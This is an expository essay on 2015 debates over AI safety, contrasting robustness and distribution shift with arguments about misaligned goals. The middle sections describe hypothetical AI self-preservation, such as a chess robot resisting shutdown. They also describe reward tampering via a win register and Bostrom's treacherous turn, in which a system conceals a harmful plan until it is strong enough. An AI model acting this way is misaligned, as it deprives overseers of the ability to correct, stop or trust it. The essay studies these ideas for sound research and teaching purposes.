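# Robustness, distribution shift and unknown unknowns as AI safety problems in 2015

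## What was being argued about AI risk by early 2015

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is robust if it behaves acceptably despite errors in its model of the world, changes in its surroundings or mistakes by its users. In 2015 several mainstream AI researchers, including Thomas Dietterich, Eric Horvitz, Percy Liang and Jacob Steinhardt, described AI safety largely in terms of robustness. A smaller group had been writing about AI safety for more than a decade, but they feared that a system would competently pursue a goal its designers or users did not intend, known as a misaligned goal. The best known of them were the philosopher Nick Bostrom, at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). These writers and institutes formed the core of what became known as the AI risk community.

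Mainstream researchers tended to think first of the learning systems they built and tested, while the AI risk community reasoned mostly about an idealised agent that nobody had built.

### How a machine learning system is made

In machine learning, engineers use a procedure to find a program's rules from examples instead of writing the rules themselves. Suppose the task is to tell whether a photograph of a forest has a tank in it. The engineers collect photographs of both kinds and label each one. They choose a model, which is a mathematical function that takes in the pixels and outputs an answer. The model's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A neural network, the kind of model behind much of the progress after 2012, can have millions of them.

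The engineers also choose an objective, a quantity that training is to make large or small. For a classifier this is usually a loss, averaged over the n training examples:

(1/n) × [ L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

Here x is a photograph, y is its correct label, f is the model with its current parameters, and L is a penalty that grows as the model's answer gets further from the label. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the average penalty. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting, the objective is to increase a score called the reward.

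A low loss on the training examples proves little, since a large enough model can store the answers. So the engineers hold back some photographs and test the finished model on those. If it gets 5 per cent of 1,000 held-out photographs wrong, sampling theory puts its long-run error rate between 3.6 and 6.4 per cent, with about 95 per cent confidence. This estimate assumes that the held-out photographs, and those the model will be used on, come from the same source as the training photographs and in the same mix. Statisticians call this source, meaning the range of cases and how often each occurs, the training distribution. The estimate doesn't apply to photographs from anywhere else. It also doesn't show how the model gets its answers, and many different rules can produce the same low loss on the same examples.

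### The argument about misaligned goals

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes how safety writing in the 2000s adopted the tools of decision theory and treated an AI system as a rational agent. Such an agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. For each available action, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. The AI risk community built a four-step argument from this model of an AI system.

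The argument starts from the claim that capability and goals can vary independently, which Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a search for good plans can serve any end. An enormously intelligent system could have calculating the decimals of pi as its only final goal. The thesis challenges the common hope that a clever enough machine would see that its goal was foolish and drop it. Bostrom borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is wholly indifferent to any pain that will fall on a Tuesday. One may call the man irrational, but he could still plan superbly. The thesis concerns only what is possible in principle. Bostrom added that a very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated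 goal, and that the thesis does not show it would be easy to give a machine any particular goal.

It also does not show that a machine would do harm. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter later published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), warned against inferring what a system would do from what it could do. In his example, a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that does not mean the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. He applied the same warning to predictions of doom, since an AI's ability to wipe out humanity is not by itself evidence that it would try.

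One argument was that almost any goal gives an AI a motive to gain resources and avoid shutdown. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless designers counteract them. His example was a chess-playing robot whose utility is the number of games it wins, and which expects to win 1,000 more if it keeps running. If it lets someone unplug it, it wins no more games. A plan with a one-in-ten chance of preventing this is worth 100 expected wins, minus any wins lost by making the attempt, so the robot can have a reason to resist even if it has no fear of death. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, extended the reasoning to breaking into other machines, taking resources, and protecting the utility function, because a robot reprogrammed to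 play checkers would win fewer chess games.

Bostrom called the same idea instrumental convergence, and he disliked the word "drive". He pointed out that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, though nobody has a drive to do it. He argued that an agent has such reasons only if its goal extends some way into the future and it is intelligent enough to see how the intermediate step would serve that goal. Seizing resources must also be worthwhile, which it may not be for an agent with poor technology or strong rivals. An ordinary chess program falls well short of these conditions, because it only compares sequences of moves on a board and has no representation of its off switch. Omohundro's claim concerns systems that can model the effects of their actions on the world, including on themselves.

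Burden et al. summarise work by Nate Soares and colleagues on the difficulty of making a system accept being shut down with a button. If the utility function scores shutdown too low, the system has a reason to resist, and if it scores shutdown too high, the system has a reason to get the button pressed. If designers set the score so that the system is indifferent, it has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever they turn out badly.

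The next step in the argument is that people cannot reliably give a machine the goal they have in mind, because intended goals are hard to specify. Muehlhauser and Helm, in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper from MIRI, considered programming a machine to want what humans want, and found that the difficulty lies in saying what humans want. Even simple goals cause trouble. Omohundro noted that if a chess robot's utility is the value of an internal register that counts its wins, its best plan is to increase the register without playing chess. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. Burden et al. explain that limiting the goal to one million paperclips does not obviously help, because the system can never be entirely certain of its count and so always has a reason to build more counting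 equipment.

Yudkowsky divided failures of this sort into philosophical ones, where the builders succeed in making something that was a bad idea, and technical ones, where the code does not do what they think it does. As an example of a technical failure, he retold a story about the US Army that he said might be apocryphal. Researchers had 100 photographs of forest with camouflaged tanks and 100 without. They trained a neural network on half of each set, and it classified the remaining 100 correctly. The Pentagon ran its own tests and found the network no better than chance. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky then discussed a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and posture, and to build the result into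 more powerful machines as their values. A network that picks out smiling people in the laboratory might respond just as strongly to a tiny picture of a smiley face. A superintelligence that used that network as its goal could fill the galaxy with such pictures.

The example matters because of an objection that machine learning later made popular. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview published by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, noted that engineers train systems to recognise faces and fly helicopters although nobody can state precisely how to do either, and asked why human preferences should be different. This weakens the claim that somebody must write human values down. But Hibbard's machine was also meant to learn its values from examples, and the problem was that it might learn the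 wrong rule. Being able to predict what people would approve of is not enough either, because by the orthogonality thesis a system could have that knowledge and use it to pursue other goals.

The conclusion is that a very capable system with a wrong goal could do irreversible harm. Bostrom wrote that human beings would be a possible threat to a system calculating pi, and a source of matter it could use. Any such system would have reasons to prevent people from correcting it, and would probably succeed if it were far more capable than its makers. They could not then use the usual engineering remedy of finding the fault and releasing a better version.

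Bostrom argued that good test results would not show that an AI system was safe. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagined decades in which driverless vehicles and military robots have fewer accidents as they get smarter. People naturally conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a much more general system in a closed environment, sees excellent behaviour, and releases it. In Bostrom's example, the system's goal is to "make the project's sponsor happy". While it is weak, it can do this only by being helpful and making money. Once it is strong enough, putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more effectively. If it thinks of this plan before it can carry it out, it has a reason to hide the plan and keep being helpful. Bostrom called the change from helping to carrying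 out the plan a "treacherous turn".

This last step is the most open to objection. Garfinkel objected that the scenarios often need a single system to make a massive jump in capability. If progress is gradual, weaker systems should show small versions of the same faults first. He also doubted arguments that predict what will be built from what most possible designs are like. Most combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane include at least one open window, but nobody builds aeroplanes that way because the process that produces them selects against it. The four steps explain how a catastrophe might come about, but its likelihood depends on how people would build such systems, which was not yet known in 2014.

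### The objection that the work was premature

Sceptics focused on this gap. Few of them examined the argument premise by premise, and even in 2020 Lempel and colleagues reported that very few sceptical experts had done so. More often, sceptics replied that it was too early to worry. Yudkowsky had already written in his chapter that he often heard people say there was no need to worry about friendly AI because we did not yet have AI.

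More careful skeptics accepted that the argument might be sound but doubted that anyone could do anything useful about it yet. Nobody knew how advanced AI would be built, and they thought a safety technique had to fit a particular design. For example, a method for checking an explicit utility function would be of little use if the machine turned out to be a large neural network with no such function written in it. They concluded that early research would mostly be wasted, and that the work should wait until there was a system to examine.

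The objection had some force. Burden et al. describe safety work before 2014 as largely theoretical, and say the rise of deep learning, which trains large neural networks with many layers, showed what advanced AI might look like. They also question the rational agent model, since humans are generally intelligent but do not obviously maximise a utility function. Omohundro had said that he did not care whether a system was made of neural nets, theorem provers or anything else, which made his argument general but gave engineers nothing to build or measure.

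Still, the objection is about when to do the research, and it does not refute the conclusion about misaligned goals. Waiting is also safe only if a warning comes early enough to act on, and the treacherous turn gives reason to doubt that it would. Yudkowsky answered that the groundwork would take years. The mainstream researchers of 2015 had another answer, based initially on faults that existing systems already showed.

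### One problem or two

Those faults looked more like the tank classifier than the paperclip factory. But the classifier and the machine with the happy sponsor both behave well under the conditions they were developed in and go wrong when those conditions change. Yudkowsky told the tank story as a warning about the goals of a superintelligence. He said such a failure is especially dangerous because the system appears to work until its context changes. Hibbard replied that the analogy does not hold for reinforcement learning in general.

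The two cases also differ. The classifier is useless on the Pentagon's photographs, while the sponsor's machine is more skilful than ever when it reaches for the electrodes and, unlike the classifier, may have concealed its plan beforehand. Whether failing when conditions change and succeeding at the wrong thing are one problem or two depends on whether the likeness or the difference matters more. If the likeness matters more, methods that keep a system dependable in unfamiliar conditions also address misaligned goals, and the researchers of 2015 were working on the older concern under another name. If the difference matters more, a system could pass every test of dependability while pursuing the wrong goal, and making it more dependable might only make it better at pursuing that goal.

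## How mainstream researchers defined AI safety as reliability

Most of what mainstream researchers wrote about safety in 2015 grew out of their field's older questions about programs that meet situations their builders never described. They did not start from Bostrom's argument. Their work led to the reliability framing, the view that AI safety is chiefly dependable behaviour under changed conditions, wrong models and unforeseen events. Researchers who held this view also considered wrong goals, but they disagreed about where wrong goals belonged.

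### The open world

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research raised one of the older questions in his July 2008 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Open World*, Horvitz (2008) borrowed the phrase "open world" from logic, where it means that a statement can be true whether or not any particular observer knows it. If a flight is missing from a booking program's database, a closed-world assumption implies that the flight does not exist, while an open-world assumption allows that it may.

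Horvitz used "open world" more broadly. The booking program has the concept of a flight and lacks only a fact, but he assumed that a system's representations and inferences are incomplete too, so its model may have no way to represent something important. He thought this was inescapable for a relatively simple reasoner in a complex and changing world, and he wanted systems to have some mechanisms for coping with it. He also used the term for the world outside the laboratory, where AI systems have to work with people and with whatever problems arise.

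In his summary of the address, Horvitz treated incompleteness as an obstacle to building agents that can "prosper" and did not mention harm. He linked incompleteness to safety more openly in a later discussion, Data & Society's *AI in the Open World*, where his concerns ranged from automation failures and biased data to "runaway AI".

### Four headings for robust AI

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter accompanied by a research agenda, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), which drew on both groups. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, Daniel Dewey worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT. Dietterich, Horvitz, Muehlhauser and Hibbard gave them feedback. More than 8,000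 people signed the letter, according to the journal version of the agenda (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016).

The three authors called AI robust if its benefits are guaranteed, and explained that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". That is a wider meaning than acceptable behaviour despite errors and changes, since a system could cope with every change in its surroundings and still do something nobody wants. They divided the computer science into four headings, three of them with a question an engineer might ask:

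- Verification: how to prove that a system has certain formally stated properties. ("Did I build the system right?")
- Validity: how to make sure that a system which meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviour or consequences. ("Did I build the right system?")
- Security: how to prevent unauthorised people from manipulating the system on purpose.
- Control: how people can keep meaningful control of a system once it is running. ("OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?")

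The difference between verification and validity is easiest to see in the form of a proof. A theorem about an AI system says:

If the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.

Programmers already had proofs of this kind for ordinary software, including one that covered the whole seL4 operating-system kernel and gave a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. In those proofs, φ describes a fixed machine that the programmers know completely, whereas a robot's designers know its surroundings only in part. They can sometimes prove that the robot acts correctly given what it knows, without modeling the real world. When the robot also learns, the available guarantees mostly assume that its examples are drawn independently from one distribution, and even then they need impractically many examples.

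A system with a flawless proof can still fail if the assumption φ is false in the real world, because the proof's guarantee then doesn't apply. It can also fail if φ is true but ψ is the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues took an example from Russell's textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the same dirt on the floor and clean it up. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

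They also allowed for a mixed case, in which satisfying ψ does damage only because φ is false. Suppose the designers of a better cleaner require it to leave nothing on the floor, and assume nothing except dirt is ever there. The cleaner works well until somebody drops a ring. One could blame either the assumption or the requirement, since correcting either would save the ring. Many failures of real systems are probably like this, which is one reason people who agree on what happened can disagree about whether the goal was wrong.

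No proof can establish that ψ itself is right, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definitions to check it against. Programmers also often find correct specifications harder to write than correct code.

The paper took up the AI risk community's concerns when it went through the four headings a second time, now for systems that might outperform people at most cognitive tasks. Under validity, it raised the question of how a machine's learned versions of human concepts would carry over to radically new contexts, which is the difficulty in Yudkowsky's smiley-face example. It expressed doubt that anyone could write human preferences down as a utility function. Even encoding the law literally was far beyond existing techniques, and would work badly because legislators expect people to apply the law flexibly, case by case. Rewards had a different problem, since a sufficiently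 capable system might manipulate its own reward signal. The paper suggested research on systems that learn values while running, for example by inferring a person's preferences from their behavior.

Under the heading of control, they repeated that a system pursuing almost any task has a reason to avoid shutdown and acquire resources, and they proposed research on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist being changed or switched off. Their near-term example was a car handing the steering back to its driver. The heading therefore covers both a driver taking over from a cooperative machine and people trying to stop a machine that has a reason to resist. A good handover procedure might do little to help in the second case.

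Russell and colleagues thought the long-term work was justified as long as the chance of very capable AI was more than negligible, just as people insure their homes against unlikely fires. They also quoted a 2008–09 AAAI panel, which Horvitz had chaired with Bart Selman. Its members were generally sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines at an accelerating pace. They still wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems to minimise unexpected outcomes, so people who doubted an intelligence explosion could still support much of the agenda.

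### Five classes of risk

Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, was president of AAAI in 2015. In *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared three days after the date on the institute's agenda, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) responded to public warnings that superintelligent machines might threaten human survival. They thought it natural for a new technology to cause new anxieties, but considered the doomsday scenarios closer to science fiction. They then discussed programming errors, cyberattacks and machines that take instructions too literally.

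That spring, *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015) reported that Dietterich considered mistakes, breakdowns and cyberattacks more realistic dangers than powerful machines that run amok. He told Oregon State University that the biggest risk was that the algorithms "may not always work". He wanted systems that stay safe even when their AI components make errors. Engineers routinely design aircraft and power stations this way, assuming that parts will fail and planning for it.

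In October, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) gave a fuller account in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals. They now listed five classes of risk: bugs, cybersecurity, the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", shared autonomy and socioeconomic impacts.

They counted as bugs not only coding errors but also the challenges of guaranteeing that a machine-learned system behaves properly and of ensuring good behaviour in situations nobody foresaw. Self-driving cars and home robots must perform well even on surprising or confusing inputs. One possible safeguard was a monitor, a second process that checks whether the system's actions fit the designer's core intentions and steps in or raises an alarm if they do not. Somebody must give the monitor a usable account of those intentions. It could then catch a system that departs from a well-specified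 purpose, but any mistake in the specification would carry over to the monitor.

In discussing cybersecurity, they noted that AI gives attackers new targets. An attacker who tampers with the training data, or with the preferences in a utility function, can change what the system does without changing the rest of its code. A system can therefore end up with the wrong goal because of an attack as well as careless design.

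The name "Sorcerer's Apprentice" comes from the tale of a boy who enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. Dietterich and Horvitz gave the example of a self-driving car whose passenger says "get us to the airport as quickly as possible!" The car might drive at 125 miles per hour and endanger pedestrians and other drivers. They wrote that many stories about out-of-control superintelligences are variations on the same theme, in which people have failed to tell a system correctly how to behave, and they did not think the problem was new. In their view, a system should work out what people intend, judge whether most people would find the requested behaviour reasonable, and know when to stop and ask.

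Their article comes closest to Bostrom here. The remedy is sensible for the car but less convincing for the superintelligence because, as the AI risk community had argued, a system can know what people want without having the goal of providing it.

"Rise of Concerns about AI" also discussed shared autonomy, in which control passes back and forth between a person and a machine. Investigators had linked airline accidents to misunderstandings when pilots took over from autopilots. Someone who has not been paying close attention lacks a detailed picture of the situation and can easily make it worse, so a safe machine must foresee when it will need a human and brief that person in time. Safety therefore depends on both the person and the machine. The paper treated socioeconomic impacts as a separate problem. It said automation was partly responsible for the widening gap between economic output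 per person and median wages, and it looked to economists and policy-makers for answers.

They doubted superintelligence because of computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory a problem requires as it gets bigger. They argued that an intelligence explosion runs counter to what was known about the limits on algorithms for learning and reasoning. For example, if every extra item in a problem doubles the work, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. A machine that makes itself much faster may therefore become only slightly better at reasoning. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, Dietterich (2015) also criticized the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, which treats AI researchers as if they were piling up "Smartonium" that would explode once there was enough of it in one place.

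The complexity argument is suggestive but not conclusive, and the researchers who made it did not claim otherwise. They acknowledged that nobody had explored the possibility in depth with formal methods, and that self-design might still bring significant jumps in competence. The argument also concerns how fast a machine could improve, not whether a very capable machine, however slowly people developed it, would have the right goal. The researchers also warned that an autonomous system with access to large weapons, major financial markets or equipment for making biologically active molecules could be dangerous without being particularly intelligent.

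They did support research on the older concern, and wrote that computer scientists must continue to investigate loss of control by any pathway, even if they judge the risk to be very small and remote. "More importantly", they urged intensive work on the near-term risks. They thought people should develop safety practices for superintelligence if study showed a significant risk. This assumes the study will finish early enough to develop those practices in time.

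### Ordinary and extraordinary engineering

In June 2015 Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning, published *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, an essay addressed mainly to other researchers. He asked whether AI deserves the same care as other technologies, such as bridges, and whether it also needs additional precautions. He firmly believed it deserves the same care, and thought machine learning did not yet offer even a typical level of safety. He also tentatively supported additional precautions for the long term.

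Ordinary engineering covers whatever good practice would require in any field. Steinhardt said that machine learning researchers could write excellent software, but he found the statistical models that the software produces deficient in four ways.

A machine learning model can have hundreds of thousands of parameters, and it is hard to tell how it arrives at a prediction. Practitioners usually looked for the inputs that had most influenced each incorrect prediction, which was laborious even for a narrow task.

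Machine learning systems are monolithic: engineers cannot divide them into parts with separate, well-defined jobs. If one model feeds another, changing the first alters the inputs that the second was trained to handle. Improving one component can therefore make the whole system worse, and engineers cannot replace a faulty part as they would replace a beam in a bridge.

Trained models are fragile because training fits a model to one range of cases, and its performance can become arbitrarily poor when the range changes. Steinhardt cited an experiment by Hal Daumé and Daniel Marcu with a program that picks out names of people, places and the like in text. It was 92 per cent accurate on one collection of texts and 58 per cent accurate on another that looked similar.

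Finally, they are poorly understood. Researchers knew that a model would work on the distribution it was trained on, and had a few results beyond that, but they had almost no practical conditions for predicting when a model trained in one situation would work in another. This problem is different from opacity, because an engineer might follow every step of a model's calculation and still be unable to say how it will do in a new city or hospital.

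Steinhardt thought that few machine learning researchers would dispute any of this, and that very little work was going into it compared with making systems more capable. He also used the four faults to answer the objection that safety research was premature, which he found quite reasonable in the abstract. He argued that some of the risks were already clear enough to study, that some would arrive in the medium term, and that much of the research would make existing systems more useful in any case.

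Extraordinary engineering deals with risks that normal practice would not cover. In this category he counted only harm to a large fraction of the world's population. He reasoned that a system that hurts a few people creates a legal liability but perhaps does not justify a major effort. He named five dangers: AI-assisted cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, a sudden wave of unemployment, opaque systems that people can no longer understand or correct, and "mis-optimization", in which a highly capable AI acquires great power and harms people in pursuit of an overly narrow goal.

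He considered each danger unlikely but not implausible, and gave two reasons for taking them seriously together. First, the total risk might be large even if each individual risk is small. Five hypothetical independent risks of 2 per cent each would together come to nearly 10 per cent. Second, if several different routes all lead close to disaster, they may have a common cause worth investigating.

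Opacity appears among both the ordinary faults and the catastrophic dangers. Engineers find it harder to correct errors in a model they can't read. If governments and markets come to depend on many such models, people might lose the ability to intervene in them at all. This danger is the ordinary fault on a much larger scale, and the same research on transparency would help with both. Mis-optimization, however, is not covered by any of the four ordinary faults. A transparent, modular and well-understood machine could still have a narrow goal, although engineers could notice it more easily.

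Steinhardt gave several reasons why highly capable AI might be unusually hard to control. A system that acts like an agent can behave in many more ways, so people's intuitions about how it will pursue a goal may be wrong. Its abilities might change quickly enough to rule out trial and error. A bridge has few jobs, and engineers can express its safety in properties such as tensile strength, but nobody knew of a short list of properties that would make a general-purpose AI safe. He also argued that machines acquire knowledge more easily than values. He rejected the strongest form of the orthogonality thesis, but thought his argument about values led to similar conclusions in many cases.

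### Five aspects of robustness

Dietterich returned to the subject in his presidential address to AAAI in February 2016. The published version, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), began with applications where people were about to use AI and where errors could kill or cause enormous losses: self-driving cars, surgical robots, stock trading, power grids and weapons. He thought the technology was not yet robust enough for any of them. He opposed putting autonomous weapons on the battlefield until there were strong guarantees for the robot and its human operators together, and he favoured a treaty to ban them.

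Dietterich divided the history of AI into three periods. From 1958 to 1984 researchers worked on "known knowns", such as chess or toy block worlds, where the program has all the relevant facts and is uncertain only because it has not finished calculating. From about 1980 they took up "known unknowns", which a system cannot observe directly but can represent and reason about. A medical diagnosis program, for example, assigns probabilities to the diseases a patient might have. Dietterich believed that a third period, of "unknown unknowns", had now begun. These are the aspects of the world that a system's model leaves out. If the patient has a disease that is not in the program, the program's probabilities for other diseases do not help.

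This is Horvitz's open world again, but with safety as the reason for studying it. All three periods in this history concern machines' knowledge of the world, and a machine with accurate knowledge may still have a misaligned goal.

Dietterich did make room for wrong goals in his definition of robustness. He listed at least five things that a high-stakes system must withstand:

- errors by its human operators;
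- misspecified goals;
- cyberattacks;
- errors in its model of the world;
- aspects of the world that it does not model.

His example of a misspecified goal was again the passenger in a hurry to reach the airport. He called it a particularly serious form of human error, because a car that took the command literally could break the law, injure pedestrians and kill the people inside it. That description fits a spoken command better than a wrong goal learned from examples, as in Hibbard's proposal.

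He said that all five mattered but spent the rest of his address on the last two, incorrect models and unmodelled phenomena. Unmodelled phenomena interested him most, because the unknown unknowns would remain even if everything else were solved. No designer can list every condition that an action depends on. For example, a car will start only if it has fuel, a charged battery and no potato in the tail pipe. Every AI system must therefore act without a complete and correct model of the world, and he reviewed eight families of technical methods for doing so.

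Computer scientists like to state a problem as an objective and then find the best solution. Dietterich warned that this approach is not robust, because it assumes the objective is correct. The best solution also tends to lie at the edge of what the model allows, where the model is most likely to be wrong. Bostrom's paperclip factory is an example of this problem. But the first four methods in Dietterich's list take the objective as given and protect the solution against errors in the rest of the model.

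Dietterich also reported some evidence that complicates his earlier argument about complexity. Satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a set of logical conditions all true, is a textbook example of a problem that is intractable in the worst case. Yet between 1998 and 2010, many separate improvements in the algorithms led to a thousandfold increase in the size of the problems that programs could solve in a fixed time. Worst-case limits are therefore a poor guide to how far programs can improve on the problems people actually give them, although this does not make an intelligence explosion likely.

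### Where the authors differed

| Author | What safe or robust AI requires | Place of wrong goals | View of superintelligence or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvitz, 2008 | Machinery for coping with an incomplete picture of the world; not yet presented as safety | None in his summary | None in his summary |
| Russell and colleagues, 2015 | A guarantee that systems do what people want | Under validity and control | Worth research if the chance is more than negligible |
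| Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015 | Dependable behaviour in high-stakes uses, along with attention to economic effects | Literal obedience to bad instructions | Doubted an intelligence explosion; supported research on loss of control |
| Steinhardt, 2015 | Ordinary engineering standards, plus precautions against global catastrophe | A separate long-term danger, "mis-optimization" | Thought control an important problem, but did not expect AI to surpass people at everything soon |
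| Dietterich, 2016 address | Acceptable action without a complete and correct model | One of five aspects, which he then left aside | Had rejected the chain-reaction picture in 2015 |

Steinhardt's essay and Dietterich's address are the furthest apart on how to classify a misspecified goal. If it is one of five aspects of robustness, a researcher who works on the other four is still working on most of the safety problem and can reasonably leave goals to a colleague. If it is an extraordinary risk, outside normal practice, the same researcher may succeed completely without reducing the most serious danger. Russell and his co-authors avoided the choice by using "robust" for both kinds of problem. They also stated most explicitly that proving a system meets its requirements is no evidence that the requirements are right.

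## Distribution shift between training and use

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is used on. Researchers could study it in existing systems by training a model on one collection of data and testing it on another.

### What can change

Let x be an input, such as a photograph, and y the correct answer. A distribution gives each pair a probability, which factors in two ways:

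p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that y is the correct answer, given the input x.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. A self-driving car trained mostly on daytime images receives more night images in use, but the correct output for any given image is the same.

The class frequencies p(y) can also change while each class looks the same as before. Suppose 90 per cent of patients with flu have a certain symptom, and 10 per cent of other patients do. If 1 per cent of patients have flu, a patient with the symptom has about an 8 per cent chance of having flu. In an epidemic where 30 per cent have flu, the chance is about 79 per cent. It rises only because flu is more common, and Bayes' rule gives the correction.

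Sometimes the relation between input and answer itself changes, which researchers call concept shift. Daumé and Marcu (2011), in *Domain Adaptation for Statistical Classifiers*, gave the example of labelling words by part of speech. In the Wall Street Journal "monitor" is almost always a verb, while in technical documentation it is most likely a noun. Even a program that learned the newspaper's usage perfectly would often mislabel the word in technical documentation.

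### Predicting the error when the shift is known

Suppose a vision system errs on 2 per cent of day images and 30 per cent of night images, and 10 per cent of its training images show night. On held-out images in the same mix, its error is:

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%

Its owners then use it somewhere with 40 per cent night images:

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 30% = 13.2%

The error has nearly tripled, although the system is the same and no image has become harder.

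Engineers can predict the second figure from the original test by importance weighting. They multiply each test result by the frequency of that kind of case in use, divided by its frequency in training. The weight for night images is 0.4/0.1 = 4, and for day images it is 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. Of 1,000 held-out images, 900 were taken by day, with 18 errors, and 100 at night, with 30 errors. The weighted count is 18 × 2/3 + 30 × 4 = 132 errors per 1,000, or 13.2 per cent. Engineers need to know only what share of images from the new place are taken at night, so they don't have to label any of them. They can also put the same weights into the training loss, which trades some accuracy by day for better accuracy at night.

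If training held no night images, the weight for night would be 0.4/0, which is undefined. The day images account for 1.2 percentage points of the error in use but give no information about the 40 per cent of cases that occur at night. The true error could be anywhere from 1.2 per cent, if the system makes no mistakes at night, to 41.2 per cent, if it is always wrong then. The estimate is also unreliable when night images are rare. If they make up 1 per cent of the data, the 1,000 test images include only ten from the night, each with a weight of 40, so one extra mistake on a night image raises the estimate by four percentage points.

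The calculation also assumes that night images from actual use are like those in the test. If the test images came from lit city streets and the car now drives on country roads, the weights for day and night will not correct for the difference. Kinds of objects missing from the training data are harder to handle, and require methods for detecting that something is new.

### When training favours a misleading cue

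This version of the tank classifier story uses invented numbers. The classifier can use two cues in a photograph, the sky and the outline of a tank. Classifying by the sky is right 95 per cent of the time in training but only 50 per cent in use, where the weather is unrelated to whether a tank is present. Classifying by the outline is right 80 per cent of the time in both. Half the photographs contain a tank, and the two cues' errors are independent.

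| Rule | Error in training | Error in use |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the sky | 5% | 50% |
| Follow the outline | 20% | 20% |

Training to lower the loss will favour the sky. Using both cues does not help. They disagree on 23 of every 100 training photographs, and the sky is right on 19 of those 23, so the most accurate rule always follows the sky. Adding more photographs from the same source or testing on held-out ones would only confirm this.

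Importance weighting could in principle correct the mistake. Photographs with a misleading sky make up 5 per cent of the training data and 50 per cent of the cases in use, so each should get a weight of 10. But finding the 50 per cent figure requires knowing which of the new photographs contain tanks, whereas the camera's clock was enough for the night images.

Engineers without labels could still notice that something was wrong, because the two cues agree on 77 per cent of photographs in training and only 50 per cent in use. But they could not tell which cue had become unreliable, because agreement would also have fallen to 50 per cent if the outline had become useless and the sky had stayed reliable. If a system has learned to pursue the misleading cue and not just to report it, a shift of this kind can also reveal that it has the wrong goal.

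### A limit on the error after a shift

A classifier's error in a new setting has a mathematical upper limit, which Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out for yes-or-no classification. They call the setting that supplies the training data the source, S, and the setting of use the target, T. Their example is a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then serves a new user. For a classifier h, with high probability:

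error in T ≤ error in S + ½ d(S, T) + sampling term + λ

The error in S is the ordinary error rate, which engineers estimate from held-out labelled cases.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the two settings differ for classifiers of the kind in use. Any two such classifiers disagree on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those shares for any pair. It ignores differences that could not affect these classifiers' mistakes. Engineers can approximate it without labels by training a classifier to tell which setting an input came from. If that classifier does little better than chance, the divergence is small.

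The sampling term allows for having only a limited number of inputs from which to estimate the divergence:

4 × √[ (2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m ]

Here m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each setting, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the classifiers are. Even for simple classifiers with V = 10, this term adds about 20 percentage points to the bound at 95 per cent confidence with 100,000 inputs from each setting.

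Finally, λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier of this kind can achieve. If λ is large, no one classifier works well in both settings, and there is little hope of learning a good target classifier from the source alone. Estimating λ requires labels from the target, because part of it is the error rate there. Ben-David and colleagues considered small values of λ the most relevant case, which is reasonable for spam if users mostly agree on what spam is.

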